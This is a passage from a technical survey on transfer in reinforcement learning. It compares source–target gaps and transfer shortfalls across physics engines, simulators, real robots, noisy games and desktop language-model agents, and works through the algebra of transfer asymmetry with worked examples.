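When experimenters change the physics instead of the level, the size of the gap depends on how much they change the parameters. Packer and colleagues chose their parameter ranges by hand so that a policy trained on the default physics would struggle in the middle range and fail in the extreme one. They therefore built a large gap into the design, and the informative result is how the gap varies between tasks and algorithms.

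The six tasks included balancing a pole on a cart, driving a weak car up a hill and making a one-legged hopper walk. The hopper's motor power, for example, was 0.75 by default, 0.6 to 0.9 in the middle range, and either 0.4 to 0.6 or 0.9 to 1.1 in the extreme range. The density of its torso and the friction of its joints also varied. Packer and colleagues trained agents for 15,000 episodes, then tested them on 1,000. They repeated the whole procedure five times, including the search for good training settings.

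They reported success rates instead of returns. A robot with a heavier torso uses more energy and so earns less reward for the same walk, which makes its returns hard to compare with a lighter robot's. Success rates are comparable because walking 20 metres means the same thing for both robots, but they don't measure how well the robot walks.

The study condensed nine combinations of training and test ranges into three numbers. "Default" is the success rate of agents trained and tested on the default physics. "Interpolation" is the rate for agents trained and tested on the middle range. "Extrapolation" is the geometric mean of three rates, two for agents trained on the default physics and tested on the other ranges, and one for agents trained on the middle range and tested on the extreme one. PPO with an ordinary feed-forward network gave these results, in per cent:

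| Task | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 100 | 100 | 86 |
| Acrobot | 87 | 73 | 65 |
| MountainCar | 100 | 84 | 90 |
| HalfCheetah | 97 | 95 | 39 |
| Hopper | 86 | 40 | 10 |
| Pendulum | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| Average | 78 | 71 | 48 |

The first two columns show scores for different policies, each tested on the range it trained on, so subtracting one from the other compares two native scores and does not give a gap. In the hopper, the fall from 86 to 40 shows that varied physics is harder to learn, but it does not measure transfer. The fall from 40 to 10 does involve transfer, though the geometric mean combines three cases into one number and becomes zero if any of them is zero.

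One task can also distort the averages. A2C, another standard algorithm, had an average extrapolation score of 64, against 48 for PPO, but almost all of that difference comes from the pendulum task. PPO never learned to balance the pendulum even with the default physics, so its low score there doesn't measure how well it handles unfamiliar physics. Without that task, the averages are 58.4 for A2C and 58.0 for PPO.

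The pendulum task also explains most of the benefit of EPOpt, a method that updates the agent using only the worst tenth of its episodes. Adding EPOpt to PPO raised the average extrapolation score from 48 to 59, but only from 58 to 60 with the pendulum excluded. EPOpt raised the hopper's interpolation score from 40 to 81, but it performed worse than plain PPO on several other tasks. Packer and colleagues concluded that, overall, ordinary algorithms trained on varied physics generalised better than methods designed to improve generalisation.

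MountainCar is the one task where the extreme range was easier, so settings further from training are not always harder. Many of its extreme settings combine a light car with a strong push, which gets the car up the hill in a few steps.

Videos of HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, suggest how varied training changes a policy. Agents trained on the default physics ran with a flat posture. Those trained on wider ranges of physics settings leaned forward and took shorter, stiffer steps. This made them slower but less likely to fall when the motors were unexpectedly strong. Some could also recover after landing on their faces.

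Later work has refined these tests. Aleksandrowicz and Jaworek-Korjakowska changed one parameter at a time, so they could see which one caused a drop. Hamed and colleagues found that more variation in training was not always better, which qualifies the 2018 conclusion.

### One task in two physics engines

All of these experiments vary parameters within one physics engine, the program that calculates how bodies move and collide. Engines also differ in how they calculate contact between a foot and the floor, and adjusting mass or friction can't remove that difference. To measure its effect, an experimenter can build the same robot and task in two engines, train a policy in each, and test it in the other.

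Jia, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *UniLab*, did this in both directions. UniLab is a system for training robots that works with two engines, MotrixSim and a version of the widely used MuJoCo called MuJoCoUni. For each of four tasks with the Unitree G1 humanoid, they trained one policy in each engine and ran each policy for 100 episodes in both engines, without further training.

| Task | Trained in MotrixSim: return there | In MuJoCoUni | Gap | Trained in MuJoCoUni: return there | In MotrixSim | Gap |
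|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 408.38 | 405.46 | 2.92 | 354.41 | 354.00 | 0.41 |
| Dance | 45.26 | 45.17 | 0.09 | 45.36 | 45.34 | 0.02 |
| Shuttle run | 45.80 | 42.28 | 3.52 | 32.64 | 31.95 | 0.69 |
| Wall flip | 84.46 | 79.46 | 5.00 | 80.61 | 77.44 | 3.17 |

Walking and dancing policies lose less than 1% of their return in either direction. The losses are larger in the shuttle run (8% and 2%) and the wall flip (6% and 4%), which involve faster movements and harder contacts. Failures increase only in the shuttle run, where the success rate falls from 100% to 92% for the policy from MotrixSim and from 97% to 91% for the other policy. If the episodes are independent, the first drop is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007), but the second could be (p = 0.13).

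The two engines use different reward weights in training. For walking, the penalty for holding the body at the wrong height has a weight of 500 in MuJoCoUni and 120 in MotrixSim, and MotrixSim adds bonuses for foot timing that MuJoCoUni lacks. If the test had used each engine's own weights, a policy moved from MotrixSim to MuJoCoUni would have lost its bonuses and received about four times the height penalty, even if the robot had moved in the same way. Jia and colleagues therefore scored each policy with the weights from its own training, wherever it ran, so each gap in the table compares two scores on the same scale.

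As a result, the scores of two policies in the same engine are on different scales. In MuJoCoUni, the walking policy from MotrixSim earned 405 and the native policy 354. The transfer shortfall of 354 − 405 = −51 reflects the reward weights, so it doesn't show that training in MotrixSim produced better walking. The experiment can therefore be used to measure source–target gaps but not transfer shortfalls.

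For the same reason, the gaps in the two directions are hard to compare. All four gaps are larger for policies trained in MotrixSim, but 2.92 and 0.41 are measured with two different rewards. The three tasks that copy a recorded movement also have a measure that doesn't depend on the weights, the average distance between the robot's joints and their positions in the recording. On the wall flip, this error grew by 1.5 cm for the policy from MotrixSim and by 1.9 cm for the one from MuJoCoUni, the opposite order to the return gaps. The order is also reversed on the dance, though both changes are under a millimetre.

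Each gap also comes from a single training run, so the table is good evidence that these eight policies still worked after a change of engine, but much weaker evidence about the two engines in general.

### A matrix of simulators

Other experiments have found far larger losses. Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *PolySim*, trained the same humanoid to copy 14 recorded movements in three simulators and tested it in those and a fourth, MuJoCo. An attempt failed if the average error in the position of the robot's body ever exceeded half a metre. To isolate the effect of the simulator, they did not randomise any physical parameters in training. The success rates, in per cent, were:

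| Trained in | Tested in IsaacGym | IsaacSim | Genesis | MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IsaacGym | 100 | 32.1 | 22.9 | 50.0 |
| IsaacSim | 14.3 | 95.7 | 60.0 | 3.6 |
| Genesis | 4.3 | 72.1 | 100 | 12.1 |

Every policy almost always succeeds in its own simulator, and the smallest loss from changing simulators is 28 points. The largest is 96 points, for the policy trained in Genesis and tested in IsaacGym. Shortfalls can also be calculated, because success has the same definition in every simulator. In IsaacSim, the policy from Genesis falls 24 points short of the native one, and the policy from IsaacGym falls 64 points short. The larger shortfall is surprising because IsaacGym and IsaacSim both come from Nvidia and use its PhysX engine, and it shows again that apparent similarity between two environments is a poor guide to transfer.

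These gaps are much larger than in the UniLab test, but no single cause stands out because the studies used different engines, movements and training methods. The lack of randomisation may have made the policies fragile. The measures also differ. A success rate with a fixed threshold can collapse when a moderate error crosses that threshold, while a return falls gradually.

Lei and colleagues propose training one policy in several simulators at once. A policy trained in IsaacGym, IsaacSim and Genesis succeeded 56.4% of the time in MuJoCo, which none of the policies had trained in. The paper's headline figure is a 52.8-point improvement over training in IsaacSim alone, but IsaacSim was the worst of the three single simulators. The improvement over IsaacGym alone is 6.4 points. The published rates are all consistent with ten attempts at each of the 14 movements. If that was the number of attempts,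 6.4 points is a difference of nine successes in 140, which could easily be chance.

Training in more simulators sometimes helped a lot and sometimes didn't help at all. Policies trained in both IsaacSim and Genesis succeeded 40% of the time in IsaacGym, compared with 14% for IsaacSim alone and 4% for Genesis alone. In MuJoCo, they succeeded only 10% of the time, slightly less than policies trained in Genesis alone. Adding a second simulator could also improve performance in the first. Policies trained in IsaacGym succeeded every time there, with or without Genesis, but adding Genesis reduced their average position error from 140 mm to 109 mm.

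The paper also includes a proof that a mixture of simulators has a smaller sim-to-real gap than any one of them. Like the simulation lemma, it bounds the gap using the distance between transitions, and it assumes that some weighted average of the simulators is closer to reality than the best single one. The result also depends on choosing the right weights, since mixing an accurate simulator with two bad ones could easily widen the gap. Finally, the proof averages the transitions themselves, whereas in training each robot stays in one simulator at a time. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the method than the proof is.

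### When a setting matters more than the engine

Changing the engine often changes other things too, such as the shapes used to detect collisions. *VMimic* (Lu and Chen, 2026) gives figures that separate some of these effects. Lu and Chen trained policies for the G1 to copy 40 long recordings of human movement, using an engine they had written for that robot, then scored the policies in MuJoCo Warp, a version of MuJoCo for graphics processors. A score of 1 means perfect tracking, and a policy that falls gets no credit for the rest of the recording.

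Moving a group of policies from one engine to the other changed their average score by at most 0.014, and policies from the end of training scored the same in both. Even the largest change may be noise, because the same policy's scores in two MuJoCo Warp runs can differ by 0.004, or by 0.01 to 0.04 if the robot falls in one of them.

One setting, whether the robot's limbs can collide with each other, had a much larger effect. Lu and Chen also tested policies from InstantTrack, another program for the same task, whose simulator let the limbs pass through each other. These policies scored 0.87 there and 0.75 in Lu and Chen's engine, where limbs collide. Turning on self-collisions in MuJoCo Warp, without changing the engine, also gave 0.75. The shapes used for collisions accounted for about 0.02, and the number of steps used to solve for contact forces made no measurable difference.

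Self-collisions make the task only slightly harder for a policy that trains with them. A newer version of InstantTrack scored 0.890 when trained with self-collisions and 0.900 without. The versions and scoring programs differ slightly, so the arithmetic is approximate, but nearly all of the loss of 0.12 seems to be a transfer shortfall. A policy that has learned to swing one leg through the other can no longer do so when the legs become solid.

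The engine has only a small effect because Lu and Chen wrote it to reproduce MuJoCo's equations, and a typical step agrees with MuJoCo's to about one part in a million. Their experiment compares two implementations of the same physics, so it does not contradict Lei and colleagues, whose simulators calculate contact in different ways. Together, the two studies suggest that the name of the simulator matters less than what it computes and which options are switched on.

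The way a policy chooses its actions can have an even larger effect. InstantTrack trains its policy inside a learned model of the simulator. In one experiment, Lu and Chen combined it with parts of their own method and trained without random noise in the imagined movements. The policy scored 0.82 in the real simulator when they added noise to its actions, but 0.09 without noise, failing on 39 of the 40 recordings. Adding noise to the imagined movements fixed the problem, but Lu and Chen did not investigate why.

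### From simulation to reality

Most engineers care about how a policy performs on a real robot. They need to know whether it will score about as well in reality as in simulation, which requires a small gap, and whether the best policy in simulation will also be the best in reality, which requires the simulator to preserve the ranking of policies. A simulator can meet one of these requirements without meeting the other.

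Suppose three policies succeed 90%, 80% and 70% of the time in simulation, and 60%, 50% and 40% in reality. Each gap is 30 points, but the simulator ranks the policies correctly, so an engineer can safely use it to choose among them. If the rates were instead 72%, 70% and 68% in simulation and 68%, 70% and 72% in reality, no gap would exceed 4 points and the average gap would be zero, but the simulator would rank the policies in reverse order.

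Kadian, Truong and colleagues proposed a measure for the second question in *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2020). Their sim-versus-real correlation coefficient is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between a set of policies' scores in simulation and their scores in reality. It is 1 in the first example and −1 in the second. Adding a constant to all the simulated scores, or multiplying them all by a positive number, doesn't change the coefficient, so it doesn't reflect the kind of error that the gap measures.

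To measure the correlation between performance in simulation and on a real robot, Kadian and colleagues made a 3D scan of a laboratory and ran the same navigation agents in the scan and in the room. With the simulator settings from a 2019 competition, the correlation for success was only 0.18, so an agent's competition ranking was a poor predictor of its success on a robot. Much of the mismatch arose because simulated agents had learned to take shortcuts by sliding along walls after hitting them, whereas a real robot tends to stop when it hits a wall. After the researchers adjusted the simulator, the correlation rose to 0.84.

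The coefficient measures how closely the points follow a straight line, so it can be below 1 even when the ranking is perfect. It also weights a mistake between two nearly equal policies as heavily as one between a good policy and a useless one. To address this, *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) adds a measure called the mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, it takes the largest difference in real performance between that policy and any other that the simulator puts in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these differences over all policies. In the upside-down example it is (4 + 2 + 4)/3, or 3.3 points, so choosing the wrong policy would lose very little real performance even though the ranking is completely wrong.

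Noise in the real tests also lowers the correlation. Suppose the true success rates of a group of policies have a standard deviation of 10 points around 50%, and each policy gets 20 real attempts. Chance then adds noise with a standard deviation of about 11 points to the measured rates. Even a simulator that gave every true rate exactly would have an expected correlation of about 0.67 with the measured rates. A low correlation can therefore mean that the simulator is poor or that the real test had too few attempts.

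More recent work has extended the idea to simulators that contain no physics equations. In 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team used Veo, a video-generation model, to predict what a two-armed robot would do. They compared its predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a policy on five tasks. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* reports that the model accurately predicted how the versions would perform relative to one another. A simulator can rank policies correctly while getting their actual success rates wrong.

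The matrix of simulators above shows how a ranking can go wrong when some of the candidates trained in the simulator used to rank them. Suppose MuJoCo stands in for reality, and the candidates are four of Lei and colleagues' policies: the three in the table and the one trained in both IsaacSim and Genesis. The IsaacGym policy is by far the best in MuJoCo but ranks last in IsaacSim, whose rank correlation with MuJoCo is −0.8. In IsaacGym, the same policy ranks first and the correlation with MuJoCo is 0.4. With four policies these numbers are only illustrative, but the cause is clear, since policies have an advantage in the simulators they trained in. A simulator that none of the candidates had used would give a fairer ranking.

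Successful demonstrations on real robots often answer neither question. Lei and colleagues trained policies in several simulators with randomised parameters, and report that all the ones they put on a real G1 worked without further training. Lu and Chen tested two policies with simulated scores of 0.867 and 0.911, and each completed the same seven trials without a fall while someone held a slack safety strap. Since both policies passed every trial, the trials don't show which is better in reality. Lu and Chen recorded joint errors only for the second policy, averaging 3.9 degrees, so the two can't be compared on that measure either. A real test can measure how well a simulator ranks policies only if it is hard enough for some of them to fail.

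## Why can transfer from A to B differ from transfer from B to A?

In Lei and colleagues' matrix of simulators, the policy trained in IsaacGym succeeded in 22.9% of its attempts in Genesis, while the policy trained in Genesis succeeded in only 4.3% of its attempts in IsaacGym. These rates are easy to compare because both policies succeeded every time in the simulator they trained in. Usually, the two policies earn different returns in their training environments. The gaps can then be unequal because more return is available in one environment, even if the policies transfer equally well in both directions.

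### What the two gaps measure

Subtracting the gap from B to A from the gap from A to B gives

[J_A(π_A) − J_B(π_A)] − [J_B(π_B) − J_A(π_B)] = [J_A(π_A) + J_A(π_B)] − [J_B(π_A) + J_B(π_B)].

The right-hand side is the two policies' total return in A minus their total return in B. The difference between the gaps therefore shows only which environment yields more return. The gaps would differ even if π_A and π_B were the same policy, in which case there would be no transfer to measure.

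The same subtraction for the transfer shortfalls gives

[J_B(π_B) − J_B(π_A)] − [J_A(π_A) − J_A(π_B)] = [J_A(π_B) + J_B(π_B)] − [J_A(π_A) + J_B(π_A)].

The right-hand side is π_B's total return over both environments minus π_A's. If the shortfall is larger from A to B than from B to A, π_B has the higher total return.

The two gaps add up to the same total as the two shortfalls, J_A(π_A) + J_B(π_B) − J_A(π_B) − J_B(π_A). This total is how much more return the two policies together earn in their own environments than in each other's, and it stays the same if A and B are swapped.

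In the invented table, the gaps are 30 and 10. They differ by 20 because the two policies together earn 160 in A but 140 in B. Each policy earns 150 across the two environments, so the shortfalls are equal at 20 and, like the gaps, sum to 40. Transfer is therefore symmetric when measured by shortfall, but normalising the scores changes the shortfalls to 0.33 and 0.40, which makes it asymmetric again. Adding a policy's scores from two environments makes sense only if a point means the same in both, so any claim about direction depends on the scale as well as the measure.

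When the native returns are equal, the gap equals the shortfall in each direction. IsaacGym and Genesis have equal native returns, so the loss is 77 points in one direction and 96 in the other by either measure.

### The algebra on real agents

*ENVS* (Zhou, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports all four results for language-model agents that operate a desktop computer. The agents attempt 300 tasks, either on an undisturbed desktop or with an interruption such as a pop-up or a window that takes the keyboard focus. The score is the percentage of tasks that an agent solves at least once in eight attempts. The algebra works for any score, including this one, which isn't an expected return.

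| | Clean desktop | Noisy desktop |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 22.7 | 20.3 |
| Reinforcement learning on the clean desktop | 26.7 | 23.7 |
| Reinforcement learning on the noisy desktop | 22.3 | 21.7 |

The gap is 3.0 from clean to noisy and −0.6 from noisy to clean. The shortfalls are −2.0 and 4.4, respectively, and each pair adds up to 2.4. The shortfalls show that the agent trained on the clean desktop is the better agent in both environments, although the gaps suggest that it transfers worse.

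The lead on the noisy desktop is only six tasks out of 300, which could easily be chance. The noisy test also differs slightly from the environment in which the second agent trained. Training had up to five interruptions on the easier tasks and none on the hardest, while the test has exactly one per task, of a kind absent from training.

The noisy training also seems to have gone badly. On the 86 training tasks, the agent solved 62.8% with interruptions, less than the starting model's 66.3%. Zhou and colleagues also trained agents with a different method, which searches for successful attempts and trains the model to imitate them. With the same two desktops, that method gave shortfalls of 0.7 and 1.3, so most of the asymmetry disappeared. Which direction transfers better therefore depends on how the agents learn as well as on the two environments.

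### Coverage

Real asymmetry can arise when training in A takes the agent through the states it will need in B, but training in B doesn't take it through the states it will need in A.

Suppose a corridor has ten cells followed by a goal at its right-hand end, and an agent earns 1 for reaching the goal. In A, the agent starts in any of the ten cells with equal probability. In B, it always starts in the cell next to the goal. An agent trained in A learns what to do in every cell, so it succeeds every time in B. An agent trained in B learns what to do only in the cell next to the goal. If it stands still in the others, it succeeds only 10% of the time in A. The shortfall is therefore 0 from A to B and 0.9 from B to A. The return gaps equal these shortfalls because both native returns are 1.

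Dann and colleagues' constant κ compares how often a policy visits a state with how often that state appears in the data. It depends on the direction of transfer for the same reason. Data from A can include everything a policy does in B even if data from B doesn't include everything a policy does in A.

Transfer depends on the states the agent visits during training, which may be far fewer than the environment contains. A robot that soon learns not to fall gets little practice at standing up, even if falling is possible. The range of states visited probably explains why some of the running robots that Packer and colleagues trained on varied physics could recover after landing on their faces.

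### Harder and noisier environments

Many engineers expect a policy to transfer more easily from a hard environment to an easy one than the reverse. Abuduweili and Liu (2022), in *An Optical Control Environment for Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, found this pattern in a simulated laser system. The system delays earlier light pulses so that they overlap and combine with later ones into a stronger pulse. Each stage doubles the number of pulses combined, so five stages combine 32. The agent adjusts the delays, which vibration and temperature changes keep disturbing, and its reward is highest when the final pulse has the most energy.

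The simulator has three modes:

| Mode | Starting delays | Average disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Near the best setting | Constant |
| Medium | Random | Constant |
| Hard | Random | Drifts slowly |

Policies trained in the hard mode worked well in the other two, but those trained in an easier mode lost performance when they moved to a harder one. Abuduweili and Liu conclude that it can be more useful to train in harder simulations, with more noise and uncertainty, before moving to a real system.

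The comparison tests each policy in all three modes, so it measures source–target gaps, which partly reflect how much energy any policy can obtain in each mode. In the main five-stage tests, agents trained with the TD3 algorithm and tested in the mode they trained in reached 0.957 of the maximum energy in the easy mode, 0.929 in the medium mode and 0.849 in the hard mode. If a policy trained in the easy mode did as well in the hard mode as an agent trained there, its score would still fall by about 0.11, and an equally successful transfer from hard to easy would raise the score by the same amount.

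The easy and medium modes differ only in where the episode starts, so comparing them tests coverage, much as the corridor does. Medium and hard differ only in the drift, so comparing them tests the effect of a harder disturbance. Abuduweili and Liu say that performance fell whenever a policy moved to a harder mode, which is consistent with both causes but doesn't show how much each contributes.

An agent trained in a hard source environment can also learn habits that lower its return elsewhere, such as the slow walk that scored 2 points less than the native policy in the safe environment. If the source is too hard, the agent may learn little that is useful.

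Difficulty also depends on the learner. In *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering*, Rusu, Flennerhag and colleagues (2022) call a version of a game harder for an agent if the agent, given the same resources, learns policies that earn less reward there. Making the aliens invisible in Space Invaders changed their agents' scores significantly, but making the bricks invisible in Breakout had almost no effect, although a person might expect both changes to make the games much harder.

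### Fast and slow robots

Asymmetry can also come from the way a machine responds to commands. Sorocky, Zhou and Schoellig (2020), in *To Share or Not to Share?*, studied this with quadrotors. A quadrotor lags behind the path given to its controller, so a learned network, called an inverse module, first alters that path to bring the actual flight closer to the desired one. They moved this module from one robot to another and counted the transfer as positive if the target robot then made smaller tracking errors than it did with no module. The transfer gain is therefore measured in tracking error, and the module corrects an existing controller, so it isn't a policy learned by reinforcement learning.

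In their simplest case, the robot's position y follows the command r according to

τ × dy/dt + y = r.

The time constant τ is the time the robot takes to cover about 63% of a sudden change in the command. Sorocky and colleagues call a robot more aggressive if it responds faster, meaning it has a smaller τ.

To make the robot follow a desired path y_d exactly, the module must send the command r = y_d + τ × dy_d/dt, which exaggerates each movement by an amount proportional to τ. If the module comes from a source robot with time constant τ_s and the target has time constant τ_t, then

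error with the module = (1 − τ_s/τ_t) × error without it.

The transfer is positive if the factor in brackets lies between −1 and 1, which requires τ_s to be less than twice τ_t. A more aggressive source always meets this condition, but a less aggressive one may not.

Suppose one robot has a time constant of 1 second and the other 3 seconds. Moving the module from the fast robot to the slow one multiplies the error by 1 − 1/3, or two thirds. Moving it from the slow robot to the fast one multiplies the error by 1 − 3, or −2, so the error doubles in size and the robot overshoots instead of lagging. If the slow robot's time constant were 1.5 seconds, transfer would be positive in both directions.

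For more general linear robots, Sorocky and colleagues consider a path that oscillates at one frequency. A complex number G describes how strongly, and with how much delay, a robot follows such a path. The error, as a share of the desired movement, is then

|G_t − G_s| / |G_s| = ψ × Ψ,

where the symmetric factor ψ is a distance between the two robots and the asymmetric factor Ψ depends on the direction:

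ψ = |G_t − G_s| / √[(1 + |G_t|²)(1 + |G_s|²)]

Ψ = √[(1 + |G_t|²)(1 + |G_s|²)] / |G_s|.

Swapping source and target changes only the |G_s| in the denominator of Ψ. A source that responds strongly makes the error smaller.

For the robots with constants of 1 and 3 seconds and a frequency of 1 radian per second, ψ is 0.35 in both directions, but Ψ is 1.8 from the fast robot to the slow one and 4.1 the other way. The resulting errors are 0.63 and 1.41 times the size of the desired movement. In this idealised model, a robot with its own module makes no error. The native scores are therefore equal, and transfer is asymmetric whether one measures the gap or the shortfall.

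The real robots behaved the same way, although the published test in both directions covers only sideways movement on a single path. The test used a 36-gram Crazyflie and a Parrot Bebop 2, which is 14.5 times as heavy and responds more slowly. Transferring the Bebop's module to the Crazyflie increased the Crazyflie's error by 13%, because the Crazyflie followed the exaggerated command too closely and overshot. Transferring the Crazyflie's module to the Bebop reduced the Bebop's error by 9%.

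Sorocky and colleagues also derived an upper limit on the error, which they could estimate before any transfer by sending simple oscillating commands to both robots. Unlike the symmetric bisimulation metric, this limit depends on the direction of transfer. With the Crazyflie as target, the limit guaranteed positive transfer from two similar sources, a lighter Crazyflie and a simulated one, and modules from these sources reduced the error by 74% on average. The limit gave no guarantee for three sources based on much heavier quadrotors, and modules from those sources increased the error in 12 of 15 tests.

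The theory assumes linear robots whose movements along each axis are independent. But a policy learned by reinforcement learning could plausibly fail in the same way. A policy trained on a robot that responds slowly may have learned to give commands that are too strong for a quicker robot.

### The Indoor-Training Effect

The optical study favours training in the harder environment. In *The Indoor-Training Effect*, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024) found many cases where training in the easier environment worked better. Agents trained in a game without noise beat agents trained in the noisy game when both were tested in the noisy game. The name comes from a comparison with tennis, where a player might learn the basic strokes better indoors than outside in the wind.

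Bono and colleagues wrote small grid versions of PacMan, Pong and Breakout. The games were small enough for a program to list every reachable state and calculate the probability of every transition. They then used a method they call noise injection, which adds a random number δ to each transition probability and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

T_δ(s, a, s′) = [ |S| × T(s, a, s′) + δ(s, a, s′) ] / [ |S| + Σδ ].

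T(s, a, s′) is the original probability of moving from state s to state s′ after action a, |S| is the number of states, and Σδ is the sum of the noise over all possible next states. The noise comes from a normal distribution with mean zero, N(0, 0.1) for low noise and N(0, 0.5) for high noise. After a move in the noisy game, the pieces can jump to positions that the normal rules would not allow.

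The formula can produce negative probabilities, because δ may be negative where the original probability was zero. If a program sets negative values to zero, and if the noise levels 0.1 and 0.5 are standard deviations, roughly 4% of moves lead to a random state at 0.1 and 17% at 0.5.

Some variations also changed the rules in more meaningful ways. Some ghosts in PacMan chased the player or teleported, and some of the computer's paddles in Pong followed the ball. Combining different grids, rules and noise levels gave 60 variations: 33 of PacMan, 18 of Pong and 9 of Breakout.

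The main agents were tabular, meaning they stored a separate value for each pair of state and action instead of using a neural network. Bono and colleagues used two standard learning algorithms, Q-learning and SARSA, each with two exploration rules. They trained each agent for 1,000 episodes, tested it on ten episodes after every ten of training, and averaged the results over 500 agents per condition.

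On the largest PacMan grid, agents trained without noise scored higher in the noisy game than agents trained with noise. This was true at both noise levels, with both algorithms and both exploration rules (p < 0.001). In noisy Pong and Breakout, agents trained without noise did at least as well as those trained with it. Agents trained with randomly moving ghosts also did better in games with teleporting ghosts than agents trained in those games. The advantage was smaller when the Pong paddle was changed, and its direction is unclear because the paper's text and captions contradict each other about which paddle was the source and which was the target.

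The effect was not universal, since native agents did better on some versions of PacMan. With 500 agents per condition, even a small difference can be statistically significant.

If A is the clean game and B the noisy one, the finding is that J_B(π_A) exceeds J_B(π_B). The shortfall from A to B is therefore negative, and the agents trained in the noisy game can't have found its best policy. The effect therefore arises from learning with limited training. Comparing the two directions would also require the noise-trained agents' scores in the clean game, but this comparison only covers scores in the noisy one.

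### Does exploration explain it?

Bono and colleagues attribute the results to differences in what the agents explored. For each pair of agents, they calculated the percentage of state–action combinations that only one of the two had tried. This percentage was higher, on average, in the games where the native agent won. When both agents had explored mostly the same combinations, the agent trained without noise did as well or better.

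They also report that this percentage correlates with the clean-trained agent's lead over the native agent, at 0.43 for PacMan and 0.26 for Pong. The positive sign is puzzling because, if the clean-trained agent does better when exploration is similar, its lead should shrink as the percentage rises. They may have subtracted the scores in the opposite order from the one they define. Otherwise, the correlation contradicts the comparison of averages.

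Even with the sign corrected, exploration explains only half of the result, which is why an agent trained without noise might lose. Noise can send that agent to states it has never seen. But if both agents have explored the same combinations, neither has better coverage, so something else must account for the wins of the agent trained without noise.

The native agent may have had little to gain from the noise. Bono and colleagues drew new noise before each game, so an agent could not learn a pattern in one game and use it in the next. If a random jump is about equally likely whatever the agent does, it adds about the same amount to the value of every action and barely affects which is best. It mainly makes later rewards less certain, much like a slightly lower discount factor. The best policies for the clean and noisy games are then likely to be very similar, and the agent can learn such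 a policy more easily without the noise.

The learning rate may have made this worse. Bono and colleagues took their settings from earlier work, including a learning rate of 0.05, so each new experience moves a stored value 5% of the way towards the latest estimate. Suppose 4% of moves cause a jump that loses PacMan 200 points. The jumps alone then give the latest estimate a standard deviation of about 39 points, and the stored value fluctuates with a standard deviation of 39 × √(0.05/1.95), or about 6. PacMan loses only 1 point per step, so these fluctuations can easily be larger than the difference in value between a direct route and a slightly longer one. A lower learning rate, or one that falls during training, would reduce them.

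This account can't be complete either. A teleporting ghost follows the same rule in every game, so the native agent could learn to allow for it, yet the clean-trained agents still did better. Randomness could still have slowed the native agent's learning in that case. A direct test of the role of exploration would give both agents the same number of experiences of every state–action pair. If the clean-trained agent still did better, exploration could not be the reason. Training the native agents for much longer, with a falling learning rate, would show whether the clean-trained agents' advantage is temporary.

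The small setting also limits the result. A tabular agent learns about each state separately, whereas a neural network can apply what it learns about one state to similar ones, which might help it average out the noise or act sensibly after an unfamiliar jump. Bono and colleagues repeated the PacMan experiments with DQN, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm, using 50 agents and 10,000 episodes, and report consistent results. But the game was still small, and they leave the wider extension to deep reinforcement learning as an open question.

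Rusu and colleagues' experiments offer a larger check, although most of the changes they studied were not noise. They trained a deep reinforcement learning agent on each of 72 variants of Space Invaders, Breakout and Freeway, with 200 million steps and a separate search for good training settings each time. Agents trained on the default games sometimes earned more on a variant than its native agent did. This happened in some versions of Timed Breakout, where the ball and bricks behave as usual but the screen shows the time instead of the score. They describe such cases as exceptions, and the native agents earned more in most variants. So the effect is possible in deep reinforcement learning but seems uncommon when each native agent is tuned separately.

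Careful training with noise can also reverse the result. In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained language-model agents to serve simulated customers who might be vague or inconsistent, using software tools that might fail or return wrong information. Training began without noise. Whenever the difference in success between clean and noisy attempts fell below 5 percentage points, the program increased the noise, up to half of all attempts. In noisy tests across two model sizes and six types of task, these agents beat agents trained with the same basic algorithm but no noise in all 12 comparisons, by 1.25 to 7 points. They also did better on standard tests without added noise.

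Zhou and colleagues also adjusted the noise to the agent's success, but their reinforcement learning with noise still failed, so a gradual schedule may not be enough. Chen and colleagues warn that adding noise carelessly can destabilise training. They kept clean attempts at every task and compared each attempt only with others of the same kind, so that an agent was not penalised simply for meeting an interruption. No experiment has separated the effect of this step from that of the schedule. Because their agents trained on a mixture of clean and noisy attempts, their success doesn't show that training only in the noisy target would be better.

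### An experiment that identifies direction

To find out which direction transfers better, an experimenter needs several agents trained in A and several trained in B, with the same algorithm and the same amount of experience. She should tune each group separately but with equal effort, because a learning rate chosen for a quiet environment may be a poor choice for a noisy one.

Some researchers, such as Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues (2020) in *Fast Adaptation to New Environments via Policy-Dynamics Value Functions*, treat the native agent, trained in the test environment itself, as an upper bound for their other methods. They note that standard algorithms can generally learn good policies for their own environments if they have enough experience and the right settings. When these conditions fail, the native agent can score below the transferred one, which makes the shortfall negative.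 The experimenter should therefore plot the native agents' learning curves, and train for longer if they are still rising. If the shortfall is negative after 1 million steps but positive after 10 million, then agents learned faster in the source environment but did not end up with a better policy.

She then runs every policy in both environments and reports all four average scores, using the same reward function within each column of the table. UniLab's test of two physics engines produced all four scores but did not use the same reward for both policies.

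To compare the shortfalls, she puts the scores from A and B on a common scale, adds each agent's two scores, and compares the average total for agents trained in A with the average for agents trained in B. In the earlier five-seed example, the agents trained in A have totals of 150, 160, 137, 157 and 146, with a standard deviation of 9.1. If five agents trained in B varied as much, the 95% interval for the difference between the averages would be about 13 points either way. Shortfalls of 25 in one direction and 15 in the other differ by only 10 points, so she could not tell them apart.

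A researcher comparing the two directions should name the measure, because "transfer is worse from A to B" could mean that B offers less return, that the policy trained in A is worse overall, or that training in A gave the agent less of a head start in B.

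## How far do language-model agents trained in one environment succeed in another?

A language-model agent can often complete some tasks in an environment before any reinforcement learning, because it starts as a pretrained model that can already read, follow instructions and answer questions. A simulated robot usually starts training with random weights and can barely stand, so nearly everything it can do in a new environment comes from its training in the old one.

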